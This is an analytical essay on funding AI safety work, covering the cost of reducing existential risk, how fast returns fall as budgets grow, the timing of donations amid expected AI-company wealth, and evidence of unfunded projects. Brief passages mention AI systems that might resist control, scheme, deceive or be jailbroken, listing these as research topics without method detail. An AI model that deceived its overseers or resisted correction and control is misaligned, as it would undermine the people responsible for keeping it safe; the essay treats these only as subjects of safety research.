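Researchers tested bed nets by giving them to some villages and not others. Sempere points out that nobody can run such a test for existential risk, because it would take several copies of the world. The obvious substitute, the record of past grants, covers only part of the calculation.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a $5 million grant funds research on a new safeguard. The research has a 50% chance of success, and companies have a 20% chance of adopting the result. Adoption would cut a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, or one basis point. The grant therefore removes a tenth of a basis point in expectation, at a price of $50 million per basis point. If adoption would cut the risk by only a hundred-thousandth, the price rises to $5 billion. A funder with a long record could check the 50% and the 20% against similar projects, but couldn't use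 past grants to tell which of the two risk reductions is right.

Even the parts that a record covers are hard to estimate if a few grants do most of the good. If one grant in 100 is an outstanding success, a review of 20 grants has an 82% chance of including none. Sempere decided against using the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark partly because its value could vary a hundredfold between years. He also thought, based on unpublished research, that its track record wasn't great.

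The absence of a catastrophe so far is very little evidence of how much risk the grants have removed. If most of the danger comes from systems more capable than today's, we would expect to have survived until now with or without the grants.

Smaller disasters may eventually provide better evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such events happen, researchers could study which safeguards prevent or limit them. That would help them estimate the effect of safety work on accidents and misuse, but a safeguard that stops a small accident might fail against a system capable of taking control.

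For now, a good record is a reason to prefer one AI safety organisation to another, but it can't show that the organisation removes a basis point of risk for less than $4 billion.

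## How fast returns fall, and whether to give now or later

The cost of reducing risk by one basis point depends on how much money the field already has. If philanthropists give AI safety more than three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, an estimate based on older grants could make risk reduction look several times cheaper than it is for a donor today. The size of that error depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows.

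### Why each doubling may achieve the same amount

The common assumption of logarithmic returns comes from an argument about problems whose cost we don't know. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who formalised the three-factor formula, asked how to value work on problems when we have very little idea of our chances of solving them, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling Goldbach's conjecture in mathematics. Such a problem might cost $10 million or $10 billion to solve. If we have no reason to favour one scale over another, a cost between $10 million and $20 million is as likely as one between $1 billion and $2 billion.

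Suppose the true cost lies somewhere between a minimum and a maximum, and we spread our belief evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a total budget is large enough is then:

chance of success = log(total budget ÷ minimum) ÷ log(maximum ÷ minimum)

If the minimum is $1 million and the maximum is $1 trillion (invented figures), the range contains about 20 doublings, and each adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Adding five points costs $100 million when going from $100 million to $200 million, but $1 billion when going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

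We would assign those chances before any work began. If the first $1 billion fails, only about ten doublings remain in the range, so the next one has a 10% chance of success. A long record of failure at a hard problem doesn't by itself mean that the next doubling is worth less.

Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from one problem to areas with many separate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a set of related policy changes. An invented example shows why the same pattern can appear. In a field of equally valuable problems, ten cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $2 million each, ten cost $4 million each, and so on. If people solve the cheapest first, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the first 20 cost $30 million, the first 30 $70 million and the first 40 $150 million. Each further ten costs slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, so each doubling of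 total spending solves about ten more.

The argument fails when we know something about how a problem is structured. The Global Priorities Project version of Cotton-Barratt's post describes a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part that needs 1,000 units of resources. Any budget below 1,000 units is certain to fail, so the early doublings achieve nothing. Developing a Covid vaccine was like this in early 2020. Nobody had spent much on one, but going from $1 million to $2 million couldn't have vaccinated billions of people. Some AI safety work may have a similar threshold. For example, an inspection scheme that covers half of the leading AI developers might achieve much less than half of what a scheme covering all of them would.

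### A formula for faster or slower falls

Logarithmic returns are one case of a more general rule:

marginal return = A ÷ (total effort)^η

The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly returns fall. If η is 0, they don't fall, and if it is 1, they are logarithmic, so doubling the effort halves the marginal return. A doubling cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4 if η is 0.5 and 2.8 if η is 1.5. A stands for everything else that affects the value of a dollar, including the size of the risk and the quality of the available projects.

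The table shows how many times smaller the marginal return becomes as yearly budgets grow, if A stays the same.

| Change in yearly funding | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 to 2026 ($168m to $1bn) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 to 2026 ($351m to $1bn) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Thirteen funders, 2025 to 2026 ($566m to $1.85bn) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |

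These figures are for the last dollar spent. If returns are logarithmic, the last dollar of Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget does a sixth as much good as the last dollar of its 2024 budget, but the dollars added since 2024 do a little over a third as much on average.

Nobody has measured η for AI safety. GiveWell's grants give a rough figure for global health, because if a funder spends until its next grant only just clears its bar, the bar is roughly its marginal return. GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six while its yearly grants grew from $427 million to about $1 billion, which implies an η of about a third if nothing else changed. The true figure is probably higher, because cuts in government aid left gaps that GiveWell could fill.

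Returns probably fall faster in AI safety than in global health. A malaria programme that has reached every child in one district can move to the next, where the work is much the same, but a funder that has already backed the best team studying deceptive models may not find another as good. This is a reason to expect a higher η in AI safety, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 0.7 or 1.5.

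The table compares yearly budgets, but Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the resources people have ever put into a problem. If funders had given AI safety $2 billion in total by the end of 2025 (an illustrative figure), another $1.85 billion would nearly double that. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return would then fall by a factor of 1.9 during 2026 instead of 3.3.

The running total suits research, because a result from 2020 still helps in 2026. The yearly total is better for ongoing work such as lobbying and monitoring new models, and where the number of experienced staff limits what a field can do in one year. AI safety includes both kinds of work, so if returns are logarithmic and A stayed the same, returns probably fell this year by an amount between the two figures.

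### What else has changed since 2024

If returns are logarithmic, A would have to be six times as large as in 2024 for Coefficient Giving's marginal return to be as high now as it was then. Several changes have probably raised A, though perhaps not by that much.

One is that many people think the risk is higher. The median estimate doubled between the last two AI Impacts surveys, which would double A for a donor who defers to the median. The mean rose less, so A would rise by only 13% for a donor who defers to the mean. The latest answers predate most of the growth in funding and don't reflect what researchers learned in 2025 and 2026.

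A change of opinion can also hide a fall in returns. Suppose a donor thought in 2024 that the risk was 5%, and now thinks it was 10% all along. By the new estimate, a dollar given in 2024 did twice as much good as the donor thought at the time. If budgets have since grown enough to halve the marginal return, the donor will expect a dollar given now to do as much good as they expected in 2024, even though it does half as much as a dollar did then.

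The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now expects powerful AI to arrive sooner, mainly because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. Many experts also expect it sooner than they used to, and some think AI could transform the world within a few years.

An earlier date can make each dollar more valuable, because less money will reach the field before the danger arrives. Suppose the field has spent $2 billion so far and will keep spending $1.85 billion a year. It will have spent $29.75 billion in total if dangerous AI is 15 years away, but only $7.55 billion if it is three years away. With logarithmic returns on the running total, a dollar is about four times as valuable in the second case. (The dates and the $2 billion are illustrative.)

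That holds only for work that people can finish within three years. A doctoral scholarship might be an excellent grant on the longer timeline but nearly useless on the shorter one. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker thinks most of its work is worth doing on either timeline, and the organisation now has a team planning specifically for AI to arrive within a few years.

The supply of good projects may also have grown. Coefficient Giving says most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from this year. Large grants show that some organisations can take a lot of money, but not that the last million does as much good as the first. If a donor now thinks the risk is twice as high and the available projects are 50% better (both figures are invented), A has tripled. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return would then be half its 2024 level.

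### AI safety against biosecurity

If returns are logarithmic, the marginal return in each cause equals its importance times its tractability, divided by its budget. Two causes therefore have equal marginal returns when their budgets are in the same ratio as their importance times tractability.

Coefficient Giving committed 5.6 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. For 2026, the $1 billion for AI is a forecast for the whole year, while the $150 million for biosecurity covers only the months to September. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace, the ratio will be just under 5.

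So the next dollar from Coefficient Giving does as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity if importance multiplied by tractability is about five times as high for AI safety. For example, AI safety could be five times as important and equally tractable, or ten times as important and half as tractable. If the product is only three times as high, the next dollar does more good in biosecurity.

We can measure importance using estimates of extinction risk from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts' estimate for AI was 3 times their estimate for engineered pathogens, and strong forecasters' was 38 times. In the table, we assume that the two problems are equally tractable and use the 2025 budgets.

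| η | How much more important AI must be for a tie | Better cause on the experts' figures | Better cause on the forecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | AI safety, by a factor of 1.3 | AI safety, by a factor of 16 |
| 1 | 5.4 times | Biosecurity, by a factor of 1.8 | AI safety, by a factor of 7 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 times | Biosecurity, by a factor of 4.2 | AI safety, by a factor of 3 |

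The experts' figures favour biosecurity over AI safety only if returns fall about as fast as the logarithmic rule implies, or faster. The forecasters' figures favour AI safety at every rate of decline considered. But they also imply a much smaller risk from AI than the experts' figures do, which weakens the case for AI safety over global health.

Both sets of figures are from 2022, and the budgets are one funder's. Governments spend heavily on disease surveillance and vaccines, some of which would help against an engineered pandemic. If that spending did as much good as another $1 billion of biosecurity work in 2025 (an illustrative figure), biosecurity effectively had more money than AI safety, whose wide total was $720 million to $830 million. The next dollar would then do more good in AI safety on the experts' figures too, at any η in the table. The case for moving money to biosecurity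 therefore depends on finding work there that governments neglect.

Coefficient Giving has kept its AI safety budget close to five times its biosecurity budget while both grew roughly six- or sevenfold. If it were equalising marginal returns, and returns were logarithmic, this would imply that it still considers AI safety about five times as important and tractable as biosecurity. But it says staff time limits both programmes, so the ratio may reflect whom it has managed to hire more than how it compares the two causes.

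### What funders say about their bars

The best evidence of falling returns would be a funder lowering its bar for grants as its budget grows, because it would then be funding projects it once would have turned down.

Coefficient Giving has published such a change in health. The blogger Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) shares a fundraising letter that quotes its current "1000x bar" for global health and wellbeing grants, meaning that each dollar must produce at least $1,000 worth of benefits. If a healthy year of life is worth $100,000, a grant must provide one for every $100 spent. The bar was twice as high before July. Coefficient Giving also uses the bar to decide how much to pay for speculative work. For example, it would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports, ten years early.

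Coefficient Giving has no equivalent public figure for AI safety. It expects to keep growing for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing, and to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, so its funding bar isn't so low that any decent project clears it. But the bar could have fallen by half since 2024 without outsiders noticing. Coefficient Giving could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of its 2026 grants that would have met its 2024 bar.

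Other funders' remarks suggest that the easiest funding gaps are already filled. In September, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* that billionaires now fund most of the obvious things in AI safety. He thought small donors could still help partisan organisations and political candidates, which can't take certain kinds of institutional money. The marginal return may therefore have fallen much further for a large foundation than for an individual who can give to a campaign.

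Beyond some point, more money could do harm. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington can take large sums for AI safety policy, and that most of them use the same tactics. If new donors give those few groups much more money, he expects opponents to organise against them and politicians to avoid the subject. He points out that heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. He proposes building a wider range of groups before the money comes. The formula above can't represent such harm, because its marginal return shrinks as budgets grow but never turns negative.

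### Anthropic's listing and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value tripled in eight months because the share price rose, and it could fall just as quickly.

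The founders haven't said how fast they will give away the $112 billion. At 5% a year, for example, they would give $5.6 billion a year across all causes. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give, but can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would hold about $75 billion at the listing price. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, and that Anthropic expects to keep much of its AI safety research inside the company. Anthropic has named the effect of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. So the fund may add very little to AI safety.

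There are two estimates of total new giving from AI wealth. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. In an interview that Stan reports, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected about $40 billion a year, which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His figure depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

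Both totals cover every cause, from universities to malaria nets. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has promised $60 million over three years for AI weather and crop forecasts for small farmers, according to *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026), an automated tracker that warns against treating such commitments as cash paid. If AI safety received 5%, 10% or 20% of $37 billion (illustrative shares) on top of this year's $1.85 billion, the marginal return would fall by these factors:

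| Share going to AI safety | Total for AI safety | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.7bn | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | $5.55bn | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 20% | $9.25bn | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |

The money may come slowly or not at all. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Giving billions away well is also difficult. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs that funding platform, as saying that a new foundation takes years to build and that applicants have every incentive to oversell themselves. However, the platform expected to grant about $20 million in its first round when it launched in July, and now expects $45 million.

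### Kaufman's case for giving before the wave

A dollar may do more good now than next year if budgets are about to rise and returns are about to fall. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pathogen-detection project at the nonprofit SecureBio, made this argument in December 2025. Transformer reports that it set off a debate among donors who expected Anthropic to go public.

Kaufman imagined a donor with $200,000 whose favourite charity will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. Giving everything now raises this year's budget by 20%, while giving everything next year raises that year's budget by 2%. If returns are logarithmic in each year's budget, giving now does about nine times as much good as waiting, and 1.7 times as much as splitting the money evenly between the two years.

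A tenfold jump in one year is much steeper than anything likely for the field as a whole. The general comparison is:

value of giving now ÷ value of giving later = (later budget ÷ present budget)^η ÷ investment growth

If budgets double over a year and the donor could earn 7% by waiting, giving now does 1.87 times as much good as giving a year later when returns are logarithmic (η = 1), and 1.3 times as much when η is 0.5. If the donor owns AI shares that double in value over the same year, waiting does as much good as giving now when η is 1, and more when η is 0.5.

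Kaufman's case weakens if large funders act on it. A foundation that expects much more money to enter the field next year should spend more of its own this year, until the last dollar does equal good in both years. Coefficient Giving cites the expected increase as one reason it is growing so fast, so part of that increase has in effect already happened. The gap between this year's return and next year's should therefore be smaller than it looked to Kaufman a year ago.

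His case also depends on which organisations the new donors choose. According to Transformer, groups that campaign to halt or restrict AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to receive much from people who own Anthropic shares. If those groups' budgets stay flat, a donor who supports them loses only time by waiting. The case for giving soon is strongest for technical research groups that Anthropic's staff already admire, because those groups will probably have plenty of money by the end of 2027.

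The EA Forum's *Funding Strategy Week (2025)* also considered this question. Donors and charities used the event to compare views on where and when to give on the Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Charities that posted on the Forum during the previous year's giving season raised between $130,000 and $150,000 in total as a result. That much money can make a difference to a small charity this winter, but it would be a negligible share of the budgets that some of these organisations may have next year.

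### Organisations need time to grow

Organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, which is another reason to give early, even if the yearly totals don't change. Coefficient Giving therefore argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years.

Suppose a research group of 20 people can grow by at most half each year without losing quality (an invented limit). It will have 45 people in two years if it starts growing now, but only 30 if it starts a year from now. No amount of money in the second year can make up the difference. One well-funded group, the new institute for mathematicians led by Jacob Tsimerman, plans to hire 10 to 30 people by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027.

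Early growth also makes later money more useful, because an organisation that has managers and a working hiring process can spend a large gift well. This counteracts the falling returns in the table above. If today's grants double the number of organisations that can use money well by 2028, the field will be able to absorb about twice as much when the wave of funding arrives.

Charities risk expanding for money that never comes. In 2022 some had counted on grants from the Future Fund, the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, before FTX collapsed amid fraud. Some had to return money they had already received. Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately, so even a crash wouldn't force charities to return past donations. But a charity that had doubled its staff because of a pledge would still have to lay people off.

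### How fast to spend a fortune

A large donor has to decide how fast to spend its money over many years. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, models this choice for AI safety funders as a group. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

In the model, funders earn interest on their capital and spend part of it each year on research and on gaining influence. Spending builds up a stock of each, with diminishing returns. The size of these stocks when AGI arrives affects whether it goes well, and nobody knows when that will be. Funders who spend too slowly may still have most of their money when it can no longer help, while those who spend too fast fund weak projects this year and give up interest that could have paid for better ones.

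Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% on some assumptions, mainly those in which AGI arrives early. They estimated that funders actually spend no more than 3%.

A much simpler model assumes that each year's spending has logarithmic returns and counts only if AGI hasn't yet arrived. The best plan is then to spend, each year, a share of the remaining money equal to the chance that AGI arrives that year. A donor who puts that chance at 5% should spend 5% of the fund. The interest rate doesn't affect this share, because interest gives the donor more dollars to spend later, but each does proportionally less good.

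If a tenth of the Anthropic founders' pledge went to AI safety (an illustrative share), Cook and Corlouer's range would mean spending $560 million to $3.9 billion in the first year. The higher figure is more than twice what all thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give this year. The founders could follow the model only if the field had enough good projects, and $560 million looks much more achievable in 2027 than $3.9 billion.

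The model dates from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its estimate of actual spending is far out of date. But its reasoning still applies. Someone who expects AGI within five years has little reason to set up a foundation that pays out 5% a year forever, as many American foundations do.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, considered the same choice for people's time in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Work done long before a danger arrives is nearsighted, because nobody yet knows what the dangerous technology will look like. A researcher who studied AI safety in 1990 could hardly have guessed how today's models work. This favours leaving direct work on the problem until the technology is better understood.

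Other work does more good when it comes early. Ord's example is setting a field's course, which is easier to change before people have committed to a plan. People who improve their skills early have more years to use them, and early recruits can bring in others. His argument favours training and field-building when the danger is decades away, and direct work when it is close.

For a donor today, Ord's argument depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. In an invented example, $1 spent on training produces $3 worth of research three years later. Training does three times as much good as funding research directly if dangerous AI is ten years away, but no good if it is two years away. A donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely should still prefer training, which does 1.5 units of good on average, compared with 1 for research. Training loses this advantage if the chance of the earlier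 date is above two thirds.

### If AI shares crash

Much of the field's money depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said their own guess would have been higher.

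An 80% fall would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. It would also reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, which Olson put at about $130 billion in October. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the two funders with the longest records in the field, also have much of their wealth in AI. So a crash could cut the budgets of most large funders at once.

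A crash would make each remaining dollar more valuable if the risk stayed the same, which is a reason to hold some money back. The table shows the expected value of a dollar that a donor keeps in cash until next year, where a dollar given today does one unit of good. It assumes that returns are logarithmic, cash earns no interest, and budgets double next year unless there is a crash. All the numbers are invented except the 10%.

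| Assumption | Expected value of the dollar next year |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of a crash that cuts budgets by 80% | 0.95 |
| Same, but safety work is half as valuable after the crash | 0.70 |
| 10% chance of a crash that cuts budgets by 50% | 0.65 |
| 20% chance of a crash that cuts budgets by 80% | 1.40 |
| First case, but the donor holds AI shares instead of cash | 0.55 |

In the first case, the crash risk almost cancels Kaufman's argument for giving now. But budgets would probably fall less than share prices, because foundations can draw on other assets and many organisations already have grants that cover two or three years. Another commenter on Chen's draft suggested that funding would do much less good after a crash, because a crash would probably mean that AI progress had slowed and the danger was further off. Either effect restores the case for giving now. A donor who thinks a deep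 crash is considerably more likely than 10%, and that AI would stay as dangerous afterwards, should keep a reserve.

That reserve should not be in AI shares. A donor who works at an AI company and holds its stock would have the least to give in the year when other funders were cutting back. The donor can protect the gift by selling some shares as soon as the rules allow and putting the proceeds into cash or bonds, then decide later where to give it.

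Donors can also give early while protecting charities against a later loss of funding. A grant that covers three years of a research group's costs lets the group start hiring now and hold the unspent money in reserve in case other donors leave. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to Epoch AI is an example. But the donor can't move the money if a better project turns up in 2028.

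## How much useful work is left undone

An extra dollar does the most good in a field where strong projects are waiting for money. The best evidence of that would be a project that a careful reviewer thought worth its cost, that missed out only because the money ran out, and that found no other backer. If the shortage were of people, money would be available but nobody suitable could be found to run the project. In AI safety, small projects still go short of money, while many of the larger ones that funders want have no one to lead them.

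### Rejections and endorsements

Grant rounds in AI safety turn down more than nine applicants in ten.

| Round | Applications | Endorsed or shortlisted | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 91 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | Over 100 | No figure | 8 | Under 8% |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
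| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | No figure | 42 | 6.4% |

The first two rows come from Manifund, which hosts grantmaking.ai, a new programme that gave away $1 million in grants of up to $50,000. The Corrigibility Research Fund spent $132,000 on research into corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The British figures are from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants to that programme came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The last row, from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*, covers a programme that isn't limited to AI safety. It was about as selective as the others, so low acceptance rates don't seem peculiar to AI safety.

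The number of rejected applications is weak evidence of unmet need on its own, because it doesn't measure how good the rejected projects were. Two grant rounds could each fund 6 of 100 applications, but one might reject 40 projects as good as the winners while the other rejects none that good.

The number of applications also depends on how much effort it takes to apply. BlueDot's form for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes, and AI can now write a passable proposal in less. In its call for founders, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated. One project can also be in several queues at once, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

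Funders also reject projects for reasons that more money wouldn't address. ACX Grants turned down some ideas that it called great because it didn't have enough money, but it rejected others because it couldn't assess them in enough depth, had conflicts of interest or found that they didn't match its approach to grantmaking.

Fellowship application numbers are even weaker evidence of useful work left undone. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) shows that many people want to work on AI policy, but fellowship applicants aren't proposing projects that lack funding.

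Endorsed projects that go unfunded are better evidence. If the 33 winners at grantmaking.ai were all among the 91 that reviewers endorsed, another 58 projects had the support of someone who knows the field and got nothing. But reviewers could see each other's scores, so one person's enthusiasm may have influenced the rest, and a project can deserve an endorsement without meeting a large funder's standard.

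Funding all 58 projects at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of the philanthropic money expected for AI safety this year. These unfunded projects are decent evidence that some good small projects lack money, but not that the field could use another billion dollars.

The British round suggests a larger backlog. The project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals after working with the applicants to improve them. If its whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average award was £450,000, and 41 more awards of that size would have cost about £18 million. That is an upper estimate, because some of the £27 million may be for later rounds. Expert reviewers also judged the full proposals, so some of the 41 probably failed on quality.

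A small grant can take nearly as much staff time to assess as a large one, so a funder short of staff will tend to favour large grants. This helps explain why $30,000 projects go unfunded in a field with so much money. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, mostly small, but its public database shows only 20 for 2025 and 13 so far for 2026.

Other funders have begun to fill that gap. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, nearly all this year, and Manifund's platform had funded about 167 projects in 2026. Some of the 58 projects may also have found money through Lightcone Commons, which had not published the results of its first round by then. The funding shortage for small projects is probably easing, but outsiders can't tell how much of it remains.

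### Rounds that outgrew their estimates

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14 million to $28 million in its main round this year, but it recommended $63 million, more than twice the top of that range. If this was because its recommenders found many more good projects than they expected, the returns to additional funding may not have fallen much.

But the amount also depends on how much the funders wanted to give. Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder for this round and is giving $29 million, and Tallinn's $34 million alone exceeds the top of the estimate. Most of the excess came from Freedom, one of the round's three tracks. The fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through that track and gave $31 million.

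The growth since 2025 came more from larger grants than from additional ones.

| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 2026 main round | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money recommended | $34.3m | $63.1m | 84% |
| Number of grants | 88 | 115 | 31% |
| Average grant | $390,000 | $549,000 | 41% |

Larger grants can be a good use of money if last year's were too small, but they are weaker evidence about how much work is left undone than a jump in the number of fundable projects would have been.

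Reviewers also disagree about whether all of these projects should exist. The company that runs the fund's process asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely good and harm were in dispute. That is a large number compared with the final list of 115 grants. One reviewer's endorsement can therefore be poor evidence of unmet need when another informed reviewer would pay to stop the project.

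In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he first served as a recommender for the fund in 2021. He found an abundance by 2024 and even more good ones in 2025, many from organizations that were outgrowing what the fund could support. He says he had no time to investigate them all seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the foundation back. But when his team looked for the grants it was missing, it was surprised by how few were both excellent and ready to start.

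The two accounts can both be right, because Zvi looked at policy groups, educators and many other organisations that had already applied, while Favaloro looked for technical research that nobody had funded yet. Together they suggest that the supply of decent projects has grown a lot since 2021, but that excellent technical ones were still hard to find more recently.

### Projects that nobody has started

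A count of applications leaves out projects nobody has proposed, and funders think there are many. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of new projects needed to be started. His examples included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better ways to monitor the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

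Coefficient Giving's staff have named other gaps:

- software that would let a company build and run its most advanced models inside protected hardware
- tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour once systems are in use
- a better system for reporting and tracking AI incidents
- ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis
- policy work in important countries that have little of it
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty

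Treaty verification also appears among Muehlhauser's examples.

Coefficient Giving hopes to fill such gaps through Project Tailwind, its call for founders. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. It argues that people have only recently started to build such institutions for AI. The foundation is paying talent scouts and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

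A lack of money doesn't seem to be holding these projects back. Suppose "dozens" means 40, and each project needs one of Tailwind's seed grants, which run from $2 million to $20 million and last 18 to 36 months. Starting all 40 would cost between $80 million and $800 million. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that this year. Giving it another $10 million for the same projects would probably add little, but a capable founder could start an organisation that wouldn't otherwise exist.

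Coefficient Giving has an incentive to describe the field as full of gaps, because a long list of urgent work helps it attract founders, grantmakers and donors. But it has offered to fund the work, so its staff presumably believe the gaps are real. They could still be wrong about how much good filling the gaps would do, and the same people choose the gaps, approve the founders and judge the results.

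A list of wanted projects can include work that someone is already doing. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, the introduction to Tailwind's ideas, warns that others may already be working on a listed problem and invites existing teams to apply. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises would-be founders to talk to those teams first, because some founders may do better to join one.

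The blog post *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* recommends more technical work on how governments could enforce limits on computing power or audit a model without exposing its secrets. It also notes that many people in AI safety had become excited about this work during the previous year, so the field was hardly empty.

Agreement between funders is somewhat better evidence of useful work left undone than one funder's list. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), written with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It suggests such countries could provide independent evaluators and help verify agreements. Both ideas overlap with gaps Coefficient Giving has named. But people in a field this small read each other's lists, so the two funders may not have reached the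 same view independently.

BlueDot has published a list of ten projects it would like to fund someone to start. All ten are in biosecurity, though it says AI safety ideas are coming. A donor comparing the two causes can't assume that only AI safety has important work that needs a founder.

Tailwind should eventually help explain why these projects haven't been started. If Coefficient Giving finds good founders for most of the projects on its list within a year, the main obstacle was probably that nobody had asked them. If most of the projects remain unstarted even after it advertises grants this large, either suitable founders are very scarce or the projects are less workable than they look.

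### Crowded and thin research topics

Research papers offer another way to look for gaps, one that doesn't depend on what funders say they want. The 2,328 safety papers counted at three machine-learning conferences since 2019 were each sorted into one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
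| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
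| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| Control (safeguards that work even if a model resists them) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Biological risks | 3 | 0.1% |
| Four other topics | 42 | 2% |

The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Much of the work on control and policy appears outside conferences, so paper counts understate it. Control has only nine papers in more than seven years, though it is the speciality of Redwood Research, one of the field's best-funded groups. Policy has 26 papers, but McAleese counted 500 people in policy and other non-technical work.

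The sorting may hide some work because each paper got only one label. A study of how to control a model by watching its actions, for example, could be counted under monitoring instead of control. Adding up all the years also hides recent changes. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on scheming and dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing.

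More research can still be useful in an area that already has many papers. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas of technical safety research, marking some as favourites and others as especially hard to get a grant in. One of the favourites was jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. Research on jailbreaks overlaps heavily with red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which have 584 papers between them. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, still wanted more, perhaps because so many models remain easy to trick.

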